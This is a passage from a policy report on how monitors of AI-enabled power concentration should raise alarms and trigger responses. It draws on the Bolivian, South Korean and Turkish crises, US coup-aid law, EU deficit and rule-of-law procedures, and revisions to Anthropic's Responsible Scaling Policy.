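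There is good evidence of serious irregularities. The auditors reported forged signatures and computer systems so insecure that nobody could vouch for the data. The EU mission's own limited study found 45 polling stations with 100 per cent turnout, and results forms to which someone had added votes for Morales's party during tabulation. The OAS's final report in December went further, alleging "malicious manipulation" (DW, *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging*, 2019). Morales rejected the allegations as politically motivated.

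The statistical part of the finding is much weaker. The OAS claimed that Morales's share of the vote jumped in the last 5 per cent of the preliminary count. *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) traced the jump to a smoothing method that is unreliable at the edge of the data. The jump disappeared when a standard alternative was used. A second OAS graph sorted times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. The paper also offers an innocent explanation for Morales's gradual gains through the evening: polling stations with less educated voters took slightly longer to report, and those voters tended to favour him. It stresses that none of this proves there was no fraud.

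Others still defend the statistical case for fraud. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* (2020) argues that the late shift in the count is hard to believe. Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover later compared the count with that of the 2016 referendum and estimated that fraud had added 2.88 points to Morales's margin. Without them, his lead would have been 7.69 points and there would have been a second round. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez reply in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024) that the two votes need not have followed the same pattern, for instance if the gap between town and country had widened since 2016.

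The irregularities in the forms don't depend on the disputed statistics, so the call for a new election was defensible. *Observing the Observers*, by CEPR, a Washington think tank critical of the OAS, accepts that the audit found real problems but says the audit offers no evidence that they changed the outcome.

For a monitor, the most useful part of this case is the order of events. On 4 November, six days before the audit team reported, an opposition committee in Santa Cruz drafted a resignation letter for Morales to sign. Idrobo and colleagues found that the first reason it gave was the "inexplicable" change in the vote trend, a claim for which it cited the OAS delegate. The weakest evidence had come out first, and Morales's opponents were already using it to demand a resignation that the OAS had not recommended. The alarm was only one cause of his fall, since many Bolivians already thought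 his candidacy illegal.

The new government then took exceptional measures of its own. Decree 4078 gave the armed forces a role in keeping public order and purported to give the security forces immunity. Amnesty International (2020) dates the decree to 14 November, the day before state forces fired on a march at Sacaba, but Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Black November* (2022), describes it as a response to the Sacaba killings. Either way, the government offered protection to forces that killed at least 23 civilians that month. Independent experts later accused the police and army of massacres and summary executions, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Bolivia security forces committed ‘massacres’*.

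The OAS may have lost trust as well. Idrobo and colleagues think its role probably affected attitudes towards it across the Americas, but they did not measure this. The repeat election took place in October 2020, after two postponements, and Morales's former economy minister won it in the first round with 55.1 per cent. That result reflects the popularity of Morales's party a year later, so it doesn't show whether the 2019 count was honest.

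### South Korea, 2024: an alarm from the president

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the alarm himself. Late on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television, claiming that "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea threatened the constitutional order. He also complained that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, kept impeaching officials and had cut his budget. A military decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the press under military control. Soldiers entered the Assembly and the offices of the National Election Commission.

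Yoon later justified sending troops to the election commission by citing a real security review. In 2023 the intelligence service had reported that hackers could break into the commission's computers. The review described weaknesses but no election rigging, and the commission said it had fixed most of them before the parliamentary election of April 2024, which Yoon's party lost. A monitor of AI power would publish many similar findings, for example that an insider could alter a model without anyone noticing. A president could easily present such a finding as proof that an insider had done so.

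South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and the president must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. Some legislators climbed fences to get inside the Assembly. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law and none voted against. Yoon lifted it about three and a half hours later. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office, finding that no such emergency had existed. The court partly credited the Assembly's vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly, which gave legislators extra time that obedient machines would not have given them.

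### Turkey, 2016: a real coup attempt and a wider purge

An alarm can be true and still serve as a pretext. On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government. Aircraft bombed parliament, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied involvement.

The coup also shows how a warning can make plotters move sooner. They had reportedly planned to start at 3 a.m., but an officer tipped off the intelligence service the afternoon before, and they began that evening instead. The earlier start probably helped defeat them, because millions of people were still awake and could go into the streets. A force of machines that needed less coordination might have lost little by starting early.

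The day after the coup attempt, the judicial council suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors, so quickly that at least part of the list had probably existed beforehand. The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July and used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 125,000 public employees over the next two years. The purge reached teachers, academics and Kurdish activists with no apparent connection to the coup. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that gave the president much more power.

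One particularly harmful indicator was use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, which the authorities treated as a sign of membership in Gülen's network. In December 2017 prosecutors acknowledged that other software had redirected more than 11,000 people to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. Use of the app might have justified further inquiry, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Turkish courts had treated it as almost automatic proof of belonging to a terrorist organisation.

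### How an alarm about AI could concentrate power

An official warning about an AI company would make nationalising it easier to defend. Suppose a monitor warns that five executives at one developer have exclusive access to the strongest AI models. The president cites the warning, declares an emergency and puts the developer's data centres under the defence ministry. The executives have lost their advantage, but the president, who already commands the army and the police, now controls the models too. Longview Philanthropy expects that sudden economic shifts could lead countries to nationalise AI development, and considers this a significant risk for power concentration.

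Sometimes the company really will be dangerous, and leaving it alone would be the worse mistake. A court could then appoint an administrator to freeze changes to the models and give auditors access, much as courts already appoint administrators to take charge of failing companies' assets. The administrator would answer to the court and have no power to use the models for the government's purposes. This would be slower than a presidential order and would need judges who could understand the evidence at short notice.

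AI developers can also use a warning about a government as a pretext for escaping oversight. If a monitor reported that a ministry was using AI to watch political opponents, developers could cite the report as a reason to stop filing safety reports with the state. They might be partly right, since a company should be able to limit the ministry's power by refusing to supply an unlawful surveillance system. But refusing to file safety reports would remove a limit on the company itself. A better remedy would keep the reporting duty but send the reports to an auditor chosen by the legislature, including its opposition members.

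### What safeguards would have done

The table applies five possible safeguards to the three cases, assuming that each had the force of law.

| Safeguard | Bolivia | South Korea | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses never enlarge the executive's powers | Would have barred Decree 4078, but not the pressure on Morales to resign | Little, because Yoon was already breaking the law | Would have barred mass dismissal by decree and left arrests to ordinary criminal law |
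| Criteria published beforehand | Could have kept the vote-trend claim out of the first statement | Already in the constitution, which made Yoon's claim easier to reject | Would have required evidence against each person |
| Equal application to all parties | Would have subjected Áñez's government to the same scrutiny as Morales's | Would have required the same doubts about the 2022 election, which Yoon won | Would have extended inquiries to governing-party politicians who had been Gülen's allies |
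| Court review | Little, because public confidence in the courts was low | Removed Yoon after four months | Failed, because the Constitutional Court declined to review the decrees |
| Expiry dates | Could have forced an earlier election or a new mandate | Unnecessary, because the Assembly acted within hours | Already existed, but parliament extended the emergency seven times |

For AI, the most valuable of these seems to be the bar on any response that enlarges the executive's powers, since it rules out the seizure of a developer by the president's office. A monitor without legal authority couldn't impose the rule, but it could state in every alarm which responses the evidence supports and which it doesn't. The OAS could have said on 10 November that its findings justified a new election but not the army's involvement in deciding who governed. That might not have kept Morales in office, but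 it would have made the findings harder to cite in support of military pressure.

Publishing criteria in advance makes it harder to invent a threat later. Idrobo and colleagues recommend that election observers decide beforehand when they will use statistics, and release their data and code with their findings. Critics found the alphabetical sorting error only after the OAS analysis files became public. A monitor could publish its main thresholds but keep a few detection methods sealed, which would make it harder for plotters to stay just inside the criteria. It could also release a hash of the sealed document, so that when it later published the document, anyone could check that it had not changed the methods to fit the accused.

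Equal application also protects the monitor's reputation, which is fragile because, as Longview Philanthropy warns, opponents may politicise the work. In the OAS's partial defence, its human-rights body, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, criticised Decree 4078 and the use of soldiers against protests. But the OAS secretary general had publicly taken a side on who had carried out a coup, and many people would have remembered that instead. A monitor's staff should describe what an actor has done and leave words such as "coup" to the courts. 80,000 Hours similarly advises less adversarial language, although wording that is too mild could let officials ignore a serious finding.

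Court review depends on judges being independent and still in their posts. Turkish police detained two members of the Constitutional Court the day after the coup attempt. South Korea's legislature was quicker than its court and could end martial law by simple majority, but this works only where the ruler's party doesn't control the legislature. Giving both institutions the power to stop a response would be safer than relying on one alone.

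Turkey's experience suggests that an expiry date needs a harder test for each renewal, such as a larger majority. The expiry must also apply to what officials did under the emergency, since the dismissals outlasted it. This is more difficult with AI, because a government that took over a developer for 30 days could copy its models and keep the copies after returning the data centres on time. The order would have to require deletion and name an independent inspector to check for it, but nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

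## Automatic triggers and discretionary judgment

When a reading crosses a threshold, either an automatic trigger starts the response or named people decide whether to respond. Turkey's purge is a reason to be wary of responses that run without anyone examining each case, but officials often do nothing when they have the choice.

### The argument and its weak premise

The argument for automatic triggers has two premises and a conclusion:

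1. The people who must act have reasons to delay.
2. A rule fixed in advance removes their choice.
3. Therefore, action follows when a reading crosses the threshold.

The first premise is plausible because a minister who suspends a police system has the same reasons for caution as a central banker who ends a boom, and may also belong to the same party as the people under suspicion. A fixed rule would give a timid official an excuse to act, and it could also deter abuse. Suppose a president would lose 100 units of something he values if parliament punished him for removing a judge's veto over surveillance. His expected loss would be 20 if he saw a one in five chance of punishment, and 100 if a fixed rule made punishment certain.

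The second premise is much weaker. Someone still has to certify that the condition has been met and carry out the response, and someone can usually rewrite the rule. Any of them can delay for the same reasons as before. Critics of automatic triggers add that rules misfire in cases their drafters didn't foresee, and that people who know the measure can manipulate it. Governments have tried enough rules of this kind to test these claims.

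### Refusing to certify a coup

American law cuts off some foreign aid when a coup removes an elected leader. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) reproduces the provision, Section 7008, which bars direct assistance to a government if the military deposed the "duly elected" head of government or played a decisive role in a coup that did. Aid can resume once the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. The ban has many exceptions, including humanitarian aid and support for elections, so its main effect is usually to stop military aid run by the State Department.

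The US law restricting aid after a military coup applies automatically only once officials decide that a coup has taken place, and it sets no deadline or format for that decision. On 3 July 2013, Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, and suspended the constitution. The State Department never decided whether this was a coup. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and the Obama administration argued that the law didn't oblige it to decide. It held back some weapons that October, but at its own discretion. Congress then passed a provision allowing aid to Egypt despite other laws.

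In Niger, soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. American officials again avoided the word "coup". Lawfare pointed out that the facts trigger the law, whether or not officials use the word. The United States paused some aid in August, and on 10 October, 76 days after the detention, it formally determined that a coup had taken place. The restriction on aid was still in force in September 2025.

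The army had removed an elected president in both Egypt and Niger, so the wording of the law doesn't easily explain the different outcomes. Egypt mattered more to American strategy, although Niger hosted an expensive American drone base. Not long before the Niger decision, Congress had also given the secretary of state the power to waive the restriction for individual programmes on national-security grounds. Congress hoped that this would lead officials to apply the law more consistently and transparently. An official who can lawfully keep one important programme has less reason to deny that a coup happened. The Niger decision fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, and the State Department first used the waiver a year later, for maritime security aid to Gabon.

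Officials have found other ways around the condition. The Congressional Research Service describes seven cases between 2009 and 2021 in which the executive branch did not invoke the restriction. In Honduras in 2009, the State Department accepted that there had been a coup but said it wasn't a "military coup". In Niger in 2010, it suggested that the president soldiers had removed no longer counted as duly elected, because he had extended his own rule. Officials suspended aid in both cases anyway, but because they hadn't invoked the restriction, they could restart the aid when they liked.

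The law would also miss many cases of AI power concentration. A president who used AI to sideline the legislature would still be in office, so nobody would have deposed a head of government. The Congressional Research Service raises the question of whether Congress should extend the law to leaders who overstay their term limits. But the executive branch would then have to certify a fact about a friendly government that is even easier to dispute.

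### Outvoting the rule on deficits

The European Union's deficit rules start from a published number, which should make certification easier. A government is expected to keep its annual deficit below 3 per cent of GDP. If it doesn't, the European Commission can recommend a series of steps that may end in a fine, and ministers from the member countries vote on them.

Germany and France broke the 3 per cent deficit limit in 2002 and were on course to do so again. In November 2003, the Commission recommended tighter supervision of both, the last stage before sanctions. On 25 November the ministers did not reach the majority needed to adopt the recommendations and agreed to put the procedures on hold. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the decision to put the procedures on hold, but it held that the ministers' failure to adopt the recommendations was not an act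 it could annul. Nobody disputed the breaches, but the ministers declined to take the next step, and many of them could expect to need similar leniency one day.

Since a reform in 2011, most fines that the Commission recommends for euro-area countries take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes them down within ten days. Previously, a fine needed a qualified majority in favour, so a government that had broken the rule was not fined if ministers failed to act. In a simplified version with twenty equal votes and a 65 per cent majority, eight opponents could block a fine under the old procedure, while thirteen are needed under the new one.

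An earlier reform of the EU's deficit rules moved the discretion to the Commission. In May 2016, when journalists asked why France had been given more time to cut its deficit, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered "because it is France". That July, ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, which obliged the Commission to propose a fine. The Commission proposed a fine of zero, as the rules allowed, and the ministers accepted. No country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by the time the EU rewrote the rules in 2024.

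The deficit rules also support the other two objections. Greece told the Commission in spring 2009 that it planned a deficit of 3.7 per cent that year. A new government revised the figure to 12.5 per cent in October, and the final figure was over 15 per cent. In March 2020 the pandemic made large deficits necessary almost everywhere, and a rule with no exceptions would have required spending cuts during the emergency. Ministers suspended the normal requirements under an escape clause that the 2011 reform had added.

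In 2015 the EU fined Spain €18.9 million because officials in the Valencia region had misreported deficit data. The EU apparently found it easier to punish a false statistic than a large deficit, perhaps because misreporting was a narrow offence that investigators could document. A legislature that wanted at least one firm penalty in its rules on AI power could apply it to falsifying logs and concealing records.

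### Two mixed designs

The same 2011 reform created a procedure in which crossing a threshold starts an inquiry. The Commission publishes an annual scoreboard of economic indicators, originally ten, that might warn of trouble such as a property bubble. Each indicator has a threshold. For example, a country's current-account balance, which is roughly its income from abroad minus its payments abroad, should average between −4 and +6 per cent of GDP over three years. The regulation forbids the Commission to draw conclusions mechanically from the scoreboard. Economists first interpret the figures, and the Commission then decides which countries need an in-depth review. It judges whether a country has an imbalance, and how serious it is, only after that review.

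Germany crossed the upper limit because its exports far exceeded its imports. The Commission opened a review in November 2013 and concluded in March 2014 that Germany had an imbalance, though not an excessive one. The Commission seems unlikely ever to fine a country for exporting too much, but the threshold did force it to examine an influential government's policy in public. Germany's surplus stayed above the limit for years afterwards.

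The weakness appears at the later stages of escalation. The European Commission has found excessive imbalances in several countries, including Italy, but as of 2018 it had never proposed the formal procedure that could lead to sanctions, which the European Court of Auditors criticised that year. An inquiry is useful even if no penalty follows, but monitored actors have less reason to take it seriously if they learn that penalties never follow.

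Banking regulators use a second mixed design, the countercyclical capital buffer. It makes banks build up extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, so that they can absorb losses when the boom ends. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a formula in 2010. It starts from the gap between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend, a close relative of the indicator that performed best in Alessi and Detken's tests. If G is the gap in percentage points, the suggested buffer, as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, is

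buffer = 2.5 × (G − 2) ÷ 8

for gaps between 2 and 10. Below 2 the formula gives zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5. A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent.

National authorities can choose another figure, but they have to explain why. In the United Kingdom, credit was far below its trend in December 2019, so the formula gave zero. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still decided to raise the buffer to 2 per cent, because it thought the trend gave too much weight to the lending boom before 2008. In March 2020, before the increase had taken effect, the committee cut the existing 1 per cent buffer to zero so that banks could keep lending through the pandemic. The formula would have been a poor guide for timing the release, because a fall in GDP raises the ratio of credit to GDP even if nobody borrows more.

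This arrangement suits AI monitoring better than a pure rule, because the formula makes inaction visible. Suppose a published rule recommended an audit whenever more than 20 per cent of an agency's surveillance orders went unread by any human. A panel could refuse the audit after a terrorist attack, but it would have to publish the figure and its reasons, and the public would see if it refused four times in a row. This puts pressure on the panel only if people pay attention. Banks, investors and journalists study the Bank of England's explanations closely, but a new monitor may have no such audience.

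### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In all of these cases the rule came, at least formally, from outside the actor it restrained, but AI companies have written thresholds for themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels in advance, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, and required stricter safeguards at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that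 kept the risk acceptable.

The thresholds did lead to some action. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says they prompted it to build better filters against misuse. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards for relevant models. It also applied safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but more demanding laboratory trials took so long that stronger models appeared before the trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to prompt governments to act. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve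 the safeguards planned for higher levels. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, discuss another of the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is the Egyptian problem again, and Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting it. Anthropic's own experience shows how much room there was for judgment. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company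 to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the obligation.

Critics disagree about how much was lost. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company has largely given up on hard commitments, but prefers that it do so openly rather than silently. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also note that the old commitment was less firm than it sounded, because since the second version a footnote had let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise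 the company wouldn't keep.

Holden Karnofsky defended frequent revision well before he led the work on the third version. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares such commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. This is a good argument for correcting thresholds that measure the wrong thing, but not for letting the developer alone decide which corrections to make, because outsiders may not be able to tell a genuine improvement from a convenient weakening of the commitment.

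The threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic reworded in April 2026 and again in July, is an example. Under the July wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), progress that is much faster than it would have been without AI does not count as "dramatic acceleration" if the overall pace stays constant. The company explains that it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and that the concept has been hard to define. That may well be right, but the threshold also determines when the company's remaining promises to delay apply. One promise covers the case where Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.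 Such a lead is close to the situation in which exclusive access to AI would be most dangerous, and Anthropic itself judges whether that situation has arrived.

In a policy entry especially relevant to AI power concentration, Anthropic recommends that developers with models this capable restrict and monitor their own staff, including the chief executive, so that no insider can get around the rules on use. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to such recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders.

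Anthropic later slowed down without a rule forcing it to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called the decision proactive, and that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. The delay counts against a simple reading of the first premise, since a company can have reasons to act early. It doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back a model when it stood to lose a lot, because the company chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether to extend it.

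Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls for legislation. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports Amodei's suggestion that Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much stronger model to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend this period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is another mixed design, with an automatic delay and a discretionary extension. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

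Under its policy, Anthropic measures its models, certifies when they cross a threshold and chooses the response, and its board can change the thresholds. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, provide some check, and since April the trust has been able to request an outside review. Still, when a company holds all four of these powers over a threshold, the threshold is best treated as a statement of intentions. It can become a constraint if outsiders take over some of the powers, starting with certification. Anthropic's public log of policy changes also helps, because a monitor could flag any weakening of a threshold and require an explanation within a fixed time.

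### Which steps to automate

These cases suggest automating steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, are easy for others to reverse, and need no cooperation from the people under suspicion.

| Step | How it should start | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the reading | Automatically | A correction can repair most of the harm from an error |
| Duty to answer | Automatically, with a deadline | An innocent agency loses only some staff time |
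| Independent audit | Automatically, within a fixed budget | It gathers the evidence that later decisions need |
| Short freeze on a change | Automatically, for a few listed events | It preserves the existing check while a court looks |
| Sanctions | By judgment, with published reasons | They may hurt people who did nothing wrong |
| Force | By judgment | Mistakes can kill and may be irreversible |
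| Removal from office | By judgment, after a hearing | The accused needs a chance to answer |

Even the automatic steps need a safeguard in case no one certifies that a threshold has been crossed. If the auditors responsible for confirming this reach no finding by their deadline, the duty to answer should begin anyway. If Section 7008 had contained such a clause, the State Department could not have left the question of Egypt open, though it could still have answered dishonestly. A waiver with published reasons would give officials a lawful way to make exceptions, so they would have less need to deny the facts.

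For sanctions, reverse voting is a useful compromise. An independent panel could recommend suspending a contract, and the recommendation would stand unless two-thirds of the legislature rejected it. The panel would still examine the case, but a reluctant majority could not block the suspension by doing nothing. The EU's experience suggests that the hardest part would be making the panel independent enough to avoid the Commission's habit of recommending nothing.

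An automatic trigger for force would itself be dangerous. If troops or armed drones moved whenever a reading passed a certain level, anyone who could falsify the reading could start a coup. Automatic removal from office has a similar problem, because a rival could manufacture the evidence and the accused would have no chance to challenge it. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove President Yoon, but the delay did limited damage because the Assembly had already ended martial law.

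The hardest case is a general who gains sole command of an armed drone fleet, because a panel may not have time to meet. The drones could be built not to arm without a second signature from an officer outside the general's command, and any attempt to remove that requirement could automatically freeze the fleet and alert a court and the legislature. A false alarm could leave a country undefended for some hours, so an army might reasonably limit the freeze to drones stationed at home and exempt those facing a foreign enemy. Engineers would have to build in these safeguards before delivery, and inspectors who didn't answer to the general would have to test them regularly.

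## The European Union: from rule-of-law reports to withheld money

EU ministers hesitated to punish one another for breaking a deficit limit that anyone could check. In Hungary and Poland they had to judge whether an elected government was disabling the courts, prosecutors and journalists who might restrain it, which is much harder to measure. Neither case involved AI, but in both an outside body watched a government slowly concentrate power and had to decide when to act.

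The EU has used three main instruments. The annual Rule of Law Report describes problems in each member country. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the EU suspend a country's vote in EU decisions, and Regulation 2020/2092, usually called the conditionality regulation, lets it withhold money.

| Instrument | Evidence | Who proposes | Who votes, and by what majority | Possible sanction |
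|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Law Report | Country visits, submissions from governments and civil society | The European Commission writes it | Nobody | None |
| Article 7, warning | A reasoned proposal, with no fixed list of sources | The Commission, the European Parliament or a third of members | Ministers, by four-fifths, with Parliament's consent | A formal finding of a "clear risk" |
| Article 7, sanction | The same, plus the country's reply | The Commission or a third of members | National leaders, unanimously, with Parliament's consent; then ministers, by qualified majority | Loss of rights, including the vote |
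| Conditionality regulation | Court judgments, audits, fraud investigations and other recognised sources | The Commission | Ministers, by qualified majority | Suspension or loss of EU funds |

Under Article 7 the accused country can't vote. A warning needs the support of 21 of the other 26 countries, and a single objection among the 26 prevents a sanction. Decisions under the conditionality regulation need a qualified majority, which usually means at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The accused country can vote, but no country can block a qualified majority alone.

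The report is supposed to supply evidence for the other two instruments, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020) lists it among the sources the Commission should consider. But no finding in the report obliges anyone to start a procedure. *Two ECA Reports Assess Rule-of-Law Efforts to Protect the EU Budget* (Wahl, 2024) summarises a review in which the EU's auditors noted that a "serious concern" in the report is not the same as a "serious and persistent breach" under Article 7 or a "breach of the principles of the rule of law" under the regulation. A government could therefore receive serious concerns every year without crossing any threshold. A monitor of AI power could avoid this mismatch by using the same scale in its routine reports as in its rules for action.

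On its own, the report has had modest results. The auditors found that governments had fully carried out only a tenth of its recommendations and had made no progress on a third. The Commission gave a more positive account in its 2024 edition, saying that 68 per cent of the previous year's recommendations had been fully or partly addressed, according to European Newsroom's *The EU better prepared to uphold the rule of law*. The figures are compatible, because the auditors counted about 57 per cent of recommendations as partly complete, but the two bodies disagree about how much credit partial reforms deserve.

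### A legal test tied to the budget

According to the legal scholar Niels Kirst, the idea of tying EU money to the rule of law came from the Commission's justice department in 2017, when officials had recognised that Article 7 wasn't working. The Commission's 2018 proposal used reverse voting, as the deficit rules do for most fines. National governments replaced this with an ordinary qualified majority and insisted on a much narrower legal test.

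Under that test, the Commission must show that a government has breached the principles of the rule of law in a way that concerns the handling of EU money, for example through procurement, audits, fraud prosecutions or the courts that review them. It must also show that the breach affects the EU budget, or seriously risks affecting it, "in a sufficiently direct way". Closing a critical newspaper would probably not meet this test, even if it helped the government stay in power.

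The imaginary decree that replaced a justice ministry lawyer with surveillance software would probably fail too. The Commission might have a case if the agency had used an EU grant to buy the software from a minister's friend without competing bids. But the case would be about the purchase, and the Commission could close it once the agency held a fair tender for the same software.

Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in court. National leaders had ended the two countries' veto of the EU's long-term budget in December 2020 by agreeing that the Commission would propose no sanctions until the court had ruled. The regulation therefore went unused for over a year after it took effect in January 2021. On 16 February 2022 the European Court of Justice (2022) dismissed Hungary's challenge, and it dismissed Poland's the same day. The two governments had argued that the regulation was a way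 around Article 7 and that "the rule of law" was too vague a standard. The court held that the regulation protects the budget and does not punish rule-of-law breaches as such, and that member countries know well enough what the principles require.

Requiring a link to the budget therefore made the regulation both weaker and easier to defend. Anyone drafting a law on AI power would face a similar choice. A law that let authorities act against "unchecked power" would cover more cases, but one that let them suspend payment for software lacking a required human approval would be far more likely to survive in court.

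### Hungary under Orbán

The European Parliament opened the Article 7 procedure against Hungary on 12 September 2018, by 448 votes to 197. Its concerns included judicial independence, corruption, media freedom and the rights of minorities and migrants. By then Viktor Orbán had been prime minister for eight years. Ministers held hearings for years afterwards but never voted even on a warning.

A sanction was even harder to impose, because the Hungarian and Polish governments had each promised to protect the other. After Poland's government changed, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, offered Hungary similar protection. Unanimity is hard to reach even without such alliances. If each of 26 governments had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 74 per cent.

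The conditionality procedure moved faster. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) sets out the steps. The Commission asked Hungary for information in November 2021 and sent a formal notification on 27 April 2022, just over three weeks after Orbán won another election. Hungary disputed the findings but offered 17 remedial measures in August, including a new Integrity Authority to oversee the use of EU funds. On 18 September the Commission proposed suspending 65 per cent of the money in three regional development programmes, or about €7.5 billion.

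Some of the evidence resembled what a monitor's dashboard might contain. The Commission had ordered a statistical study of more than 270,000 Hungarian public contracts from 2005 to 2021, which showed that contracts were going to fewer companies and that companies linked to the ruling party had become more likely to win. The Commission compared these patterns with tender records for particular companies, and also relied on audits and fraud investigations. Combining the evidence made the case stronger, because a statistical pattern might have an innocent explanation and a single rigged tender might be an exception.

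On 15 December 2022 ministers suspended 55 per cent of the money instead of 65. The Council estimated the suspended amount at about €6.3 billion (IEU Monitoring, 2022). Ministers also barred new EU grants to the public interest trusts that ran many of Hungary's universities, which cut those universities off from the Erasmus+ exchange programme and Horizon Europe research funding.

The official reason for the lower percentage was that Hungary had completed many of its remedial measures. But in the same week, Hungary dropped its vetoes of an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the roughly €1.1 billion reduction was a reward for reform and how much was a concession for dropping the vetoes.

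Hungary later lost part of the suspended money permanently. Under the regulation, a suspended commitment expires if the EU hasn't restored it by the end of the second year after its budget year. Hungary lost just over €1 billion this way at the end of 2024 and a similar sum a year later. The government therefore faced a new deadline every December and knew how much it would lose by missing it. But expired money gives the EU no further leverage, because a government can't win it back by reforming.

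### The disputed release of December 2023

The EU was also withholding other money from Hungary under the general rules for regional funds, which require respect for fundamental rights, including independent courts. Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023, and the Commission accepted it on 13 December. Hungary could then claim €10.2 billion from a separate part of the same budget (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023), though the €6.3 billion stayed frozen.

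The next day, national leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had opposed. He left the room, and the others approved the talks in his absence. The EU's auditors criticised making decisions on Hungary's money and Ukraine's membership at the same time. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that there had been no blackmail and that Hungary had met the legal conditions. The European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission in March 2024.

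Hungary may have met the written conditions, and the timing may still have been political. Meeting the conditions also left the government free to weaken other checks. On 12 December, the day before the release, Hungary's parliament passed a law creating an office to investigate organisations suspected of serving foreign interests. Critics saw the law as a threat to journalists and campaign groups, and the Commission began legal action against it within two months. A monitor that attached rewards to a few indicators would face the same problem, so it should check for new damage elsewhere before declaring an improvement.

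### After the April 2026 election

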